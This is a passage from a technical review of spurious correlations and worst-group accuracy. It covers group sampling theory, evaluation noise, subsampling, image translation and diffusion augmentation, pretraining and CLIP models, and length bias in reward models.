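Chatterji and colleagues tested the prediction on neural networks using photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They began with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, kept a fifth of these for validation, and measured test accuracy on 1,000 of each. Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about six points, while adding only cats raised it little or not at all and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original five-to-one ratio raised accuracy by less than two points more than adding the dogs alone.

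The networks were trained with weighted losses and early stopping, and the pattern was similar with group DRO and one other robust loss. The minority was a whole class, as in the first theorem. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the number of minority examples limits accuracy, but it doesn't test whether majority examples help a small group within a class. It also doesn't measure the exponent.

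### Choosing which group to sample

The bound applies to a dataset that has already been collected, but a hospital or a polling company can often decide whom to sample next. Learning theorists study this case as multi-distribution learning. The learner repeatedly picks one of *k* groups and receives a new example from it. The aim is a classifier whose loss in its worst group is within ε of the lowest worst-group loss that any classifier in a given class can reach.

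Suppose first that the class contains a finite number *H* of classifiers. If the learner draws the same fixed number of examples from each of the *k* groups, it needs about *k* ln *H*/ε² examples in total. If it can choose which group to sample from as it goes, about (ln *H* + *k*)/ε² is enough, ignoring constants and smaller logarithms. With 100 groups and ln *H* = 500, the first total is 50,000/ε² and the second is 600/ε².

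Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, extended this to infinite classes, where the VC dimension *d* takes the place of ln *H*. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Their algorithm needs about

$$\frac{d+k}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, which matches the known lower bound apart from logarithms. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, independently proved a nearly identical result and concludes that learning from many distributions takes essentially no more data than learning from one.

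The algorithms treat the task as a game in which one player chooses the classifier and the other chooses the mixture of groups on which that classifier does worst. Group DRO similarly shifts weight towards the worst group. But on Waterbirds it keeps reusing the same 56 photographs, whereas a multi-distribution learner draws new examples. The standard is also easier to meet here, because the learner is compared with the best classifier in a limited class, while Chatterji and colleagues compare with the best classifier of any kind.

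The result of Zhang and colleagues lets the learner answer with a random choice among several classifiers. If it must use a single classifier from the class, some problems require about *dk*/ε² examples, which removes most of the saving. The learner also needs to collect data in rounds. In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) reach about (*d* + *k*)/ε² examples in roughly √*k* rounds. When some classifier in the class makes no errors, they find that *r* rounds require about *dk*^(Θ(1/*r*))/ε examples, so even a few rounds can greatly reduce the number needed.

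A simpler approach is to collect a pilot sample, fit learning curves to it and calculate the best mix for the rest. Rolf and colleagues tried this on Goodreads with 2,500 reviews from each of two genres. On average, the calculated mix gave a lower worst-group loss than sampling the genres equally or in proportion to the population. But for a new sample of 40,000 reviews, the calculated share of one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82% across ten pilots.

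### Measuring accuracy on a small group

Scarcity affects evaluation too. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is *A* and one tests it on *m* independent examples, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{m}}$$

At an accuracy of 85%, an estimate from 56 examples has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends more than nine points either way. The standard error is 3.1 points with the 133 waterbirds on land in the original Waterbirds validation set, and 9.9 points with the 13 in the skewed version. Reducing it to one point takes about 1,275 examples from that group alone.

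Comparing two classifiers is somewhat easier when both are tested on the same images, because only the images that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference in accuracy. If the classifiers are equally accurate and exactly one is right on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference on 56 images is 4.2 points. It would be 6.7 points if each classifier were tested on its own independent set of 56 images.

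Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. If four groups all have a true accuracy of 85% and each is tested on 56 examples, the lowest of the four measured values will be about five points too low on average. The worst group in a table may therefore differ from the others only by chance.

Choosing a model by its validation score has the opposite effect, because it makes the winner's measured accuracy too high. Suppose ten combinations of training settings all have a true worst-group accuracy of 85%, with the same group worst each time, and we keep the one that scores highest on 56 validation examples from that group. If the measurement errors were independent, the winner would appear to be about 92% accurate, though its true accuracy would still be 85%. Errors on the same images are correlated, so the real exaggeration is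 smaller. The choice is still close to random when the true differences are only a few points, as they often are between penalties or stopping times.

Repeated training runs don't remove this uncertainty if they all use the same test images. Chatterji and colleagues quote worst-group accuracies on CelebA of 86.9% ± 1.1 for group DRO and 85.6% ± 2.3 for subsampling, with 95% intervals. The intervals overlap, so these figures can't establish which method is better. If the intervals cover only the variation between runs, the uncertainty about accuracy on new photographs of blond men is even larger.

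## Which changes to the training data help, and why?

Discarding majority examples or adding new minority examples, whether a program generates them or people collect them, changes the set of distinct examples that a network has to fit. Giving a rare example more weight adds nothing to this set.

### Discarding majority examples

Subsampling keeps every example of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others. In CelebA this leaves 1,387 images per group, which together make up 3.4% of the training set. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, a large network trained on this subset had a worst-group test error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted model, a small network trained on all the images, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. Larger models had lower worst-group error with subsampling but higher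 worst-group error with reweighting.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* compared more methods on four datasets. It tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, and its last column gives the average change when the choice was limited to models with weak weight decay and no early stopping.

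| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Change with weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.3% | 67.6% | −9.4 points |
| Reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 72.0% | 69.6% | −12.0 points |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 71.8% | 68.9% | −1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 69.9% | 78.0% | −10.3 points |

ERM did much better on CelebA here than in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, presumably because of the extensive tuning. The three methods that use group labels in training differ by more than chance only on MultiNLI.

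The methods differ more clearly in the last column. Group weights lose their effect as training continues, so reweighting and group DRO need regularization. Subsampling hardly needs it, because it removes some of the examples that determine the max-margin classifier. Subsampling is also faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 33 for reweighting and 39 for group DRO.

Subsampling still needs group labels in the validation set. Choosing models by average validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.4 points for subsampling and 14.9 points for group DRO.

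### Why a smaller dataset can give a better classifier

Balancing may help because it means a network that relies on the shortcut has to memorize more images than one that relies on a core feature. In the full Waterbirds training set, a network that relies on the background has to memorize 240 of 4,795 images, while one that relies on a core feature with a 10% error rate has to memorize about 480. Subsampling leaves 224 images, 56 from each group. The background points to the wrong class in 112 of them, so the first network has to memorize 112 images and the second only about 22.

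The formula for the cost of memorization gives the same answer without counting. Let *w_c* and *w_s* be the weights on a perfect core feature and on the shortcut, and *S* the squared length of each example's noise. If the shortcut matches the class in exactly half of *n* examples, the max-margin classifier minimizes

$$w_c^2+w_s^2+\frac{n}{2S}\left[\max(0,1-w_c-w_s)^2+\max(0,1-w_c+w_s)^2\right]$$

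Changing the sign of *w_s* leaves this expression unchanged. The expression is also strictly convex, so its minimum must be at *w_s* = 0. Multiplying the shortcut's scale by ten would not move the minimum, although it made the classifier rely on the shortcut much more in unbalanced data. Real samples are never perfectly symmetric, so some weight on the shortcut can remain by chance.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* includes a simulation of this kind, with a nearly perfect core feature, a shortcut feature at four times the scale, and 1,200 noise features. The model trained with ERM used the shortcut and memorized the exceptions. Subsampling led the model to use the core feature. Reweighting did too, but only when training stopped at the right time.

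In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) propose a mechanism that doesn't depend on memorization. A max-margin boundary lies halfway between the closest points of the two classes. These are extreme points of their class, and the larger the sample, the more extreme they usually are.

Suppose there is one input, with a large class centred at −μ and a small class at μ, both with standard normal noise. The boundary then lies at

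$$b=\frac{\text{largest value in the large class}+\text{smallest value in the small class}}{2}$$

With 3,498 examples, the most extreme value is typically about 3.44 standard deviations from the centre. With 56, it is about 2.10. The boundary therefore moves by (3.44 − 2.10)/2 = 0.67 standard deviations towards the small class. Discarding examples from the large class until both have 56 moves the boundary back to the middle, apart from random variation.

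If the noise is uniform instead, both classes soon contain points near the edge of their range, so the boundary stays near the middle even if we discard no data. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for groups. There, the extreme points of the large groups can tilt the boundary towards the shortcut.

They tested the idea by reducing the 2,048 features of a trained ResNet-50 to the four combinations that explained about 99% of the variance. On Waterbirds, a last layer fitted to these four combinations had a worst-group accuracy of 66% with unbalanced data and 89% with balanced data. On CelebA, the figures were 40% and 83%. The features also had longer tails than a uniform distribution. With only four inputs, the last layer has little capacity to memorize training examples, so the result favours extreme points as the explanation. But the earlier layers had already been trained on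 these datasets and could have memorized examples then.

The small size of the effect is a problem for this explanation. In the example with one input, the training data are typically separable once μ exceeds about 2.77. At that distance, the displaced boundary misclassifies 1.8% of the small class, compared with 0.3% for a boundary in the middle, and both errors shrink as μ grows. The relative difference is large, but networks trained on Waterbirds misclassify tens of per cent of the worst group. Chaudhuri and colleagues claim only that the mechanism might contribute to the success of subsampling.

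Removing only the few majority images closest to the boundary could test which of the two mechanisms is responsible. This should help nearly as much as balancing the groups if the cause is extreme points, but much less if it is memorization, because the shortcut would still fit most of the remaining images.

Neither mechanism explains why discarding so much data does so little harm. Chatterji and colleagues explain this with a lower bound showing that extra majority examples can't improve the worst-case rate unless the groups overlap substantially. The bound explains why subsampling matches other methods, but not how it can beat ERM on the full data.

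### What discarding costs

Subsampling discards examples that could have helped to estimate the core feature. In the earlier task with 512 inputs and no shortcut, if all groups share the same core direction, cutting the training set from 4,795 examples to 224 raises the error from 2.4% to 5.5%. Subsampling is still worthwhile if the shortcut would have added more than three percentage points to the worst group's error.

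Subsampling hurts accuracy more when the task needs more data. Chatterji and colleagues collected published results in which subsampling came within one to four points of the best method on most datasets. One exception was an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where subsampling reached 53.1% and the best method reached 59.5%.

The other exception was MultiNLI, where subsampling reached 68.9% and group DRO 78.0%. Balancing the six groups leaves only 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs. Since few hypotheses contain a negation word, the network also has to learn much that is unrelated to the shortcut. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* suggests that removing such a mild shortcut improves accuracy less than losing the data reduces it. Group DRO can correct for the shortcut more gently because its weights depend on the current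 losses.

Reweighting keeps all the pairs but reached only 69.6%. The paper argues that reweighting resembles subsampling when training stops early, because the network has then been trained on only part of the majority data. This seems doubtful for MultiNLI, where the selected model stopped after two epochs. If each epoch had as many draws as there are training examples, those two epochs covered about 64% of the largest group, whereas subsampling keeps 2%. They also used each of the 1,521 entailment pairs with a negation word about 45 times. Excessive repetition of these pairs may be a better explanation.

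### Translating images between subgroups

Subsampling equalizes the groups but still leaves only 56 waterbirds on land. Goel and colleagues' model patching creates new images for small groups by translating images from other groups. For example, it turns a photograph of a waterbird on water into one with land behind the bird.

The method requires group labels for the training set and has two stages:

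1. For each class, train a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators that translate between the two subgroups in opposite directions. Other networks, called discriminators, learn to distinguish translated images from real ones, and the generators learn to fool them. A further loss requires that translating an image there and back recovers the original.
2. Translate each training image into both subgroups of its class. Train the classifier with group DRO and a consistency loss, which penalizes it for giving the two versions different predictions.

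Translating each image to the other background and back encourages the generators to preserve the bird and removes the need for paired photographs of the same bird on both backgrounds. Goel and colleagues trained the Waterbirds generators on equal numbers of images from the two subgroups in each class, with 56 per subgroup for one class and 184 per subgroup for the other.

The consistency loss uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the predicted class probabilities for the two versions and *m* is their average, then

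$$\mathrm{JS}(p_1,p_2)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,m)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For waterbird probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 the loss is 0.01, and for 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.37. A second term keeps the average prediction for the translated images close to the prediction for the original.

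The theory behind the method assumes that every image belongs to a coupled set, which contains one version of the same bird for each background. Let *Ŷ* be the prediction, *Z* the subgroup and [*X*] the coupled set. The mutual information *I*(*Ŷ*; *Z* | [*X*]) measures how much the background reveals about the prediction for a given bird. Goel and colleagues prove that this mutual information equals the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between predictions for the true versions.

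This condition is stricter than making the predictions independent of the background within each class. A classifier could recognize 90% of waterbirds on each background but miss different birds on each. Its predictions for waterbirds would be independent of the background, but changing the background behind a particular bird could still change the prediction.

The true versions are not available, so training compares translated ones. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence obeys the triangle inequality, which allows a comparison in three steps: from the true image on land to its generated version, from there to the generated version on water, and from there to the true image on water. This gives

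$$I(\hat Y;Z\mid[X])\le\mathbb E\left[\left(\sqrt{L_s}+\sqrt{G_1}+\sqrt{G_2}\right)^2\right]$$

where *L_s* is the consistency loss and *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the translation errors in the two subgroups. Small errors add up quickly. If each of the three is 0.01, the bound is 0.09, which still allows predictions of 0.9 on one background and 0.53 on the other.

The bound also doesn't quite cover the experiments, because the proof measures translation error with a discriminator that takes an image and its translation together as input, while the experiments used a standard CycleGAN. Independence from the background doesn't guarantee accuracy. A classifier that always predicts "landbird" is perfectly independent of the background, so the classification loss has to rule it out.

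In a test with handwritten digits, the subgroups were clean digits and digits with a zigzag drawn over them. The estimated mutual information between predictions and subgroups was 0.67 for ERM, 0.33 for group DRO and 0.02 for model patching. Adversarial training, which tries to remove subgroup information within each class, gave 0.69, about the maximum for two subgroups.

### What model patching achieved

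On Waterbirds, model patching raised worst-group accuracy to 89.1%, compared with 83.8% for group DRO:

| Group | ERM | Group DRO | Model patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.9% | 94.5% | 90.8% |
| Landbird on water | 75.1% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.7% | 88.2% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on water | 95.0% | 92.4% | 89.6% |

Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% for tuned group DRO, but they cropped the images, which removed some of the background. Goel and colleagues used the full images, which they say makes the task harder.

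Goel and colleagues also report higher average accuracy, but they average over a test set in which each class is split evenly between backgrounds. When groups are weighted by their share of the training data, average accuracy falls from 96.8% for ERM to 93.5% for group DRO and 90.5% for model patching. Model patching lowers accuracy on the largest group by eight points.

Adding the consistency loss to group DRO greatly reduced the gap between training and validation loss for the 184 landbirds on water. One would expect this if the consistency loss makes memorization harder, because a detail of one photograph is less useful when the prediction must also hold for a translated version.

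Adding the translated images to ordinary training helped much less, giving a worst-group accuracy of 76.9%. Images from two other generators gave 63.1% and 73.1%. So most of the improvement comes from the training method, which includes group DRO and the consistency loss.

Goel and colleagues also varied the weight on the consistency loss and the images it compares. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

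| Images compared | Weight 20 | Weight 50 | Weight 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images from the two subgroups | 74.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary augmentations | 87.5% | 88.5% | 79.2% |
| Translated images | 82.0% | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Translated images with ordinary augmentations | 89.1% | 90.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary augmentations such as rotations, colour changes and covering part of the image don't swap land backgrounds for water, but they came within a point of the translated images at the best weight. This weakens the case that translation between subgroups is essential on Waterbirds. General regularization may account for much of the gain.

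The results at weight 200 show the harm that can occur when a change to the image distorts the class. A colour change may remove the plumage that distinguishes two birds, and the consistency loss then penalizes the classifier for using plumage. A stronger loss makes the classifier ignore more of this useful information. A translator that altered the bird along with the background should cause the same harm. Goel and colleagues didn't test this with deliberately bad translations, but on CelebA their generator was unstable and they chose a version by looking at its images.

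In that experiment, they first removed most of the women who were not blond, to strengthen the link between gender and hair colour. Worst-group accuracy was 83.9% with model patching and 82.2% with group DRO, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.1 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

In the skin lesion data, all 1,843 malignant training images lack a bandage, so reweighting the groups cannot teach the network about malignant lesions with one. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 65.0%, no better than the 65.6% for ERM. Model patching reached 77.5%. It translated only benign images, adding and removing bandages, and required the same prediction for both versions. This discourages the classifier from using a bandage as evidence that a lesion is benign.

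However, the AUROC was 92.5% for both ERM and model patching, so the patched classifier was no better at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones. Much of the gain in worst-group accuracy could therefore come from predicting "malignant" more often. The test set also contains no malignant lesions with bandages. Goel and colleagues made such images artificially and used activation maps to show that the patched classifier attended to the lesion, but this is weaker evidence than measured accuracy.

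### Generating images with diffusion models

More recent methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, often guided by a written description. Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *DDB*, argue that a minority group can be too small for reweighting to work. They keep the background of a majority image and replace the object that determines the class. For example, putting a waterbird into a photograph of a landbird on land gives a new image of a waterbird on land. Waterbirds has 3,498 photographs of landbirds on land, so the new images can have far more varied backgrounds than the original 56 photographs of waterbirds on land.

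*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) objects that the unchanged background can still carry dataset-specific shortcuts. How serious this is should depend on the mix of new images, because a background that appears equally often with both classes no longer reveals the label.

However, traces of the editing can become a shortcut. If a generator adds only blond men to CelebA, a classifier can learn to label generated images as blond. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) describes a precaution from earlier work, training first on balanced synthetic images and then on real ones so that the two never appear together.

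Their own method generates images without group labels:

1. Convert the training images to features with a pretrained network and cluster each class separately.
2. Give each cluster a new word, and fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion on captions that combine the class name with that word.
3. Generate as many images as the training set contains, with small clusters receiving more images than large ones.
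4. Train an ordinary classifier on the real and generated images together.
5. Retrain its last layer on a second generated set, with equal numbers from each cluster.

A cluster of size *N_k* receives new images in proportion to 1/*N_k*. If the clustering splits a common type of image into several small clusters, that type can receive too many new images. Suppose one type has 100 images in ten clusters of ten, and another has ten images in one cluster. All eleven clusters are the same size, so the common type would receive ten elevenths of the new images. Luo and colleagues therefore merge clusters whose learned words have similar meanings. Merging the common type's ten clusters into one would give the rare type ten elevenths of the new images instead.

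The next table gives the worst-group accuracies that Luo and colleagues report, including results for other methods. MetaShift is another image dataset. The DaC method separates the parts of an image that determine the class from the rest and recombines them across images.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 73.2% | 44.6% | not given |
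| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| DaC | Validation | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.9% | 88.9% | not given |

SAGE comes close to methods with group labels, but it also draws on Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a vast collection of images outside these datasets. The generated pictures of waterbirds can therefore contain things that the 56 originals do not. The lower bound of Chatterji and colleagues doesn't apply to a learner with such outside data.

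DaC does well on Waterbirds, perhaps because Sagawa and colleagues made that dataset by pasting birds onto backgrounds, which makes the two easy to separate. It does worse than SAGE on CelebA, where hair and gender are harder to separate in photographs of faces.

Rare clusters are also not necessarily the groups on which a classifier fails. Luo and colleagues note that some may differ only in pose or lighting, in which case the generator adds images for differences that cause no errors.

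### Collecting more minority examples

New photographs avoid generator artefacts, but someone has to find them. If they come in the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, finding a hundred waterbirds on land would take about 8,600 photographs. Searching for that group directly could take far fewer.

Chatterji and colleagues' cat and dog experiment supports collecting more images of the rare class, since only those clearly raised accuracy. But the new images changed both the balance and the variety of the training data, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. It also doesn't show how many images can be added before more stop helping.

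The memorization count gives a rough target for removing the shortcut's advantage. Suppose the 4,555 majority images in Waterbirds stay and the best core feature has error rate *e*. The shortcut then requires more memorization than the core feature once the number of minority images satisfies

$$n_{\min}>\frac{e}{1-e}\times 4{,}555$$

| Core feature's error rate | Minority images needed | Beyond the present 240 |
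|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 281 | 41 |
| 10% | 507 | 267 |
| 16% | 868 | 628 |

These estimates are far below the 4,315 new minority images needed to match the majority. They may be too low if the shortcut has a larger scale than the core feature, because the classifier can then keep relying on the shortcut for longer as minority images are added.

When the core feature predicts the label perfectly, the number of minority examples needed depends instead on the shortcut's scale relative to the core feature's and on how hard it is to memorize examples. In the linear model described earlier, with a shortcut on ten times the core feature's scale and *S* = 100, the shortcut supplies 71% of the margin when there are 10 minority examples. With 25, it supplies just under half, and the model begins to classify new minority examples correctly.

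Whether it helps to collect more data in the same proportions also depends on how noisy the core feature is. If it is noisy, doubling the dataset doubles how much the model must memorize, whichever feature it uses, so the shortcut keeps its advantage. If the core feature predicts the label perfectly, doubling the dataset adds exceptions to the shortcut but none to the core feature, so the model relies less on the shortcut.

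*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* questions the advice to "just collect more data", because subsampling does so well on a small part of each dataset. That is a good argument against collecting more majority examples, but the same result supports collecting more examples of the rarest group. Each new image of a waterbird on land lets subsampling keep one more image from each of the other three groups, until every group has 184 images, the size of the next-smallest group.

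Even without a shortcut, each new example helps less as the group grows. If real groups behave like the task with 512 inputs, the first few hundred examples are worth the most effort to find.

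## Do pretraining and scale remove the problem?

Developers who can't collect more minority examples often start with a network pretrained on a large, general collection of images or text, then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on their own task. Pretraining can greatly improve accuracy on minority groups, but it doesn't reliably remove shortcuts and can introduce new ones.

### Two ways pretraining can help

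Pretraining can make the core feature easier to extract. Last-layer retraining worked well on Waterbirds largely because ImageNet features already contained much of the information about birds. With better features, a network that relies on the birds also has fewer training examples to memorize. By the earlier count for Waterbirds, relying on the birds requires less memorization than relying on the background once the core feature's error rate falls below about 5%.

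Pretraining can also reduce the number of minority examples needed. In the earlier task with 512 inputs and no shortcut, a classifier trained on 56 examples had an error of 13.5%. If pretraining concentrated the same information in 50 inputs, the same formula would give 3.5%.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tested the second effect on two shortcuts. In MultiNLI, a premise usually entails a hypothesis that repeats its words. The test set HANS contains pairs where this rule fails, such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists". In QQP, a set of question pairs, two questions with the same words are usually paraphrases. The test set PAWS contains pairs where swapping words changes the meaning. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but learned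 from ten times as much text.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, not pretrained | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining and model size helped a great deal on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS. The training sets for both tasks contain a few counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut. MultiNLI has 727 non-entailment pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and QQP has 247 non-paraphrase pairs with identical words. Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from MultiNLI, starting with those that had the most word overlap. When they removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models performed close to chance on HANS, whereas removing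 as many random examples did no harm. So these models had learned the exception from the counterexamples in MultiNLI, and pretraining alone was not enough.

Some exceptions also take more examples to learn than others. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on HANS, which is built from a few templates, every model quickly reached 100% accuracy. On PAWS, the models had difficulty reaching 90% even with 11,990 examples.

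Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) also found that minority examples matter for pretrained language models. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, they fine-tuned each model a second time, only on examples it had forgotten during training or never learned. These included many minority examples, and the second round substantially improved results on test data where the shortcuts fail.

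Better pretraining does not always narrow the gap between groups. *AGRO* (2022) reports that larger and better pretrained models had higher average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, but that the gap between these two accuracies stayed the same.

### Image-text models

Image-text models such as CLIP learn from captioned images. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. To classify a photograph, a user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", and picks the description whose numbers are most similar to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no training examples from the task. Any shortcut must therefore come from pretraining or from the wording of the descriptions.

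In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 vision-language models on CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars has two classes, city cars and country cars. Each image is a composite of a car, an urban or rural background, and an additional urban or rural object, such as a traffic light or a cow, so there are eight groups.

A version of SigLIP was the best model on both datasets, with a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars. The CelebA figure is about the same as the 88.9% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with group DRO, which used the class and group labels of all the training images. This is strong evidence that pretraining can replace minority examples from the task, although picking the best of 194 models by test accuracy exaggerates the result a little. Sarridis and colleagues measured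 overall accuracy only on ImageNet (83.1% for this model), so their results don't show the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on either dataset.

Other models did much worse. The next table gives the rank correlation between each property of a model and its accuracy.

| Property | ImageNet, overall | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
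| Size of pretraining data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often differ in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model's accuracy was 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, 0.6 lower in the worst CelebA group and 4.2 lower in the worst UrbanCars group. The UrbanCars drop is weak evidence that size does harm, because the results varied across the 11 model series. From the smallest to the largest model in each series, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose in four, fell in six and stayed the same in one. Five of the six falls were in SigLIP or its successor SigLIP2.

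Results can also vary unevenly with model size within a series. In one SigLIP2 series, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 82.4% for the smallest model, 34.4% for the next and 50.4% for the largest. The middle model did worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. A shortcut could cause this, but so could a misplaced decision boundary, because zero-shot classification has no training step to adjust the boundary. The wording of the descriptions also affects the results. With a different set of 80 templates, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

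*From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at separating true members of an ImageNet class from misleading images. It used AUROC, which depends on how the model ranks images, not on where the decision boundary lies. This may be why its conclusion about size is more favourable. The claim that size stops helping when there are two shortcuts is based only on the UrbanCars dataset.

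Sarridis and colleagues recommend carefully selected pretraining data, and they attribute a 25-point difference on UrbanCars to selection alone. Models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. But models trained on the filtered dataset DataComp-1B did no better on UrbanCars than those trained on CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered dataset of the same size. Both averaged 62.0%. On CelebA, the filtered data did much better, at 81.1% against 52.7%. The averages cover different mixes of architectures, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of filtering.

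Pretraining on captions also creates errors that an ordinary classifier would not make. *From What to How* identified over 220 failures, many of which involved text in the image or ambiguous words such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers but did significantly worse with ambiguous words and text in images. More detailed descriptions helped, especially with text in images.

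However, errors on unusual backgrounds don't always come from the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traced CLIP's errors on the CounterAnimals benchmark to differences in viewpoint and scale, and to confusion between similar animals. These errors had been attributed mainly to backgrounds.

### Reward models and answer length

A reward model is a language model that developers fine-tune to score answers, usually so they can train a chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. If *r_w* is the score of the preferred answer and *r_l* the score of the other, the loss is ln(1 + *e*^(−(*r_w* − *r_l*))). This is the logistic loss from before, with the difference in scores as the margin.

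Length can act as a shortcut for reward models, because the preferred answer is often the longer one. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) divided the test pairs of one preference dataset into two groups. The preferred answer was longer in 58% of the pairs. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, with the ordinary loss and with a method that discourages using length.

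| Model and training | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen, length-corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma, length-corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

With ordinary training, accuracy was 24 points lower for Qwen and 33 points lower for Gemma when the preferred answer was shorter. Neither group is small, so a shortage of examples can't be the main cause.

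The log-odds argument can explain most of this gap. Length alone adds only ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32 to the log-odds, but even a weak cue matters when the evidence about quality is weak too. Suppose that this evidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that its mean lies a distance μ from zero on the side of the preferred answer, and that it is equally strong in both groups. The predictor with the best average accuracy then has these accuracies in the two groups:

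$$\Phi\left(\mu+\frac{0.32}{2\mu}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\left(\mu-\frac{0.32}{2\mu}\right)$$

The ordinary Qwen results correspond to μ = 0.52 and the Gemma results to μ = 0.41. The formula then gives gaps of about 21 and 29 points, only slightly smaller than the measured gaps. The models therefore seem to use length only a little more than the predictor that does best on average would. If a model could judge quality with 90% accuracy without using length, the same cue would produce a gap of only four points. Better pretraining could therefore shrink the gap, but only if people's preferences are consistent enough to allow such accuracy.

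The correction by Zhao and colleagues trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then penalizes the correlation between this prediction and the reward model's scores. The prediction can follow a curve, which was useful because scores rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens (short pieces of text) and then levelled off.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer detailed answers, so length isn't purely a shortcut. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which balancing the data by length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer even when they were not safer.

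Estimates of how strongly reward depends on length are fairly similar, although people describe them differently. *PIKA* (2025) calls a correlation of 0.31 mild and concludes that length isn't the dominant factor. In its data, the longest of five answers won 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 for three reward models with about eight billion parameters. A correction meant to reduce length bias raised the highest of these correlations to 0.44.

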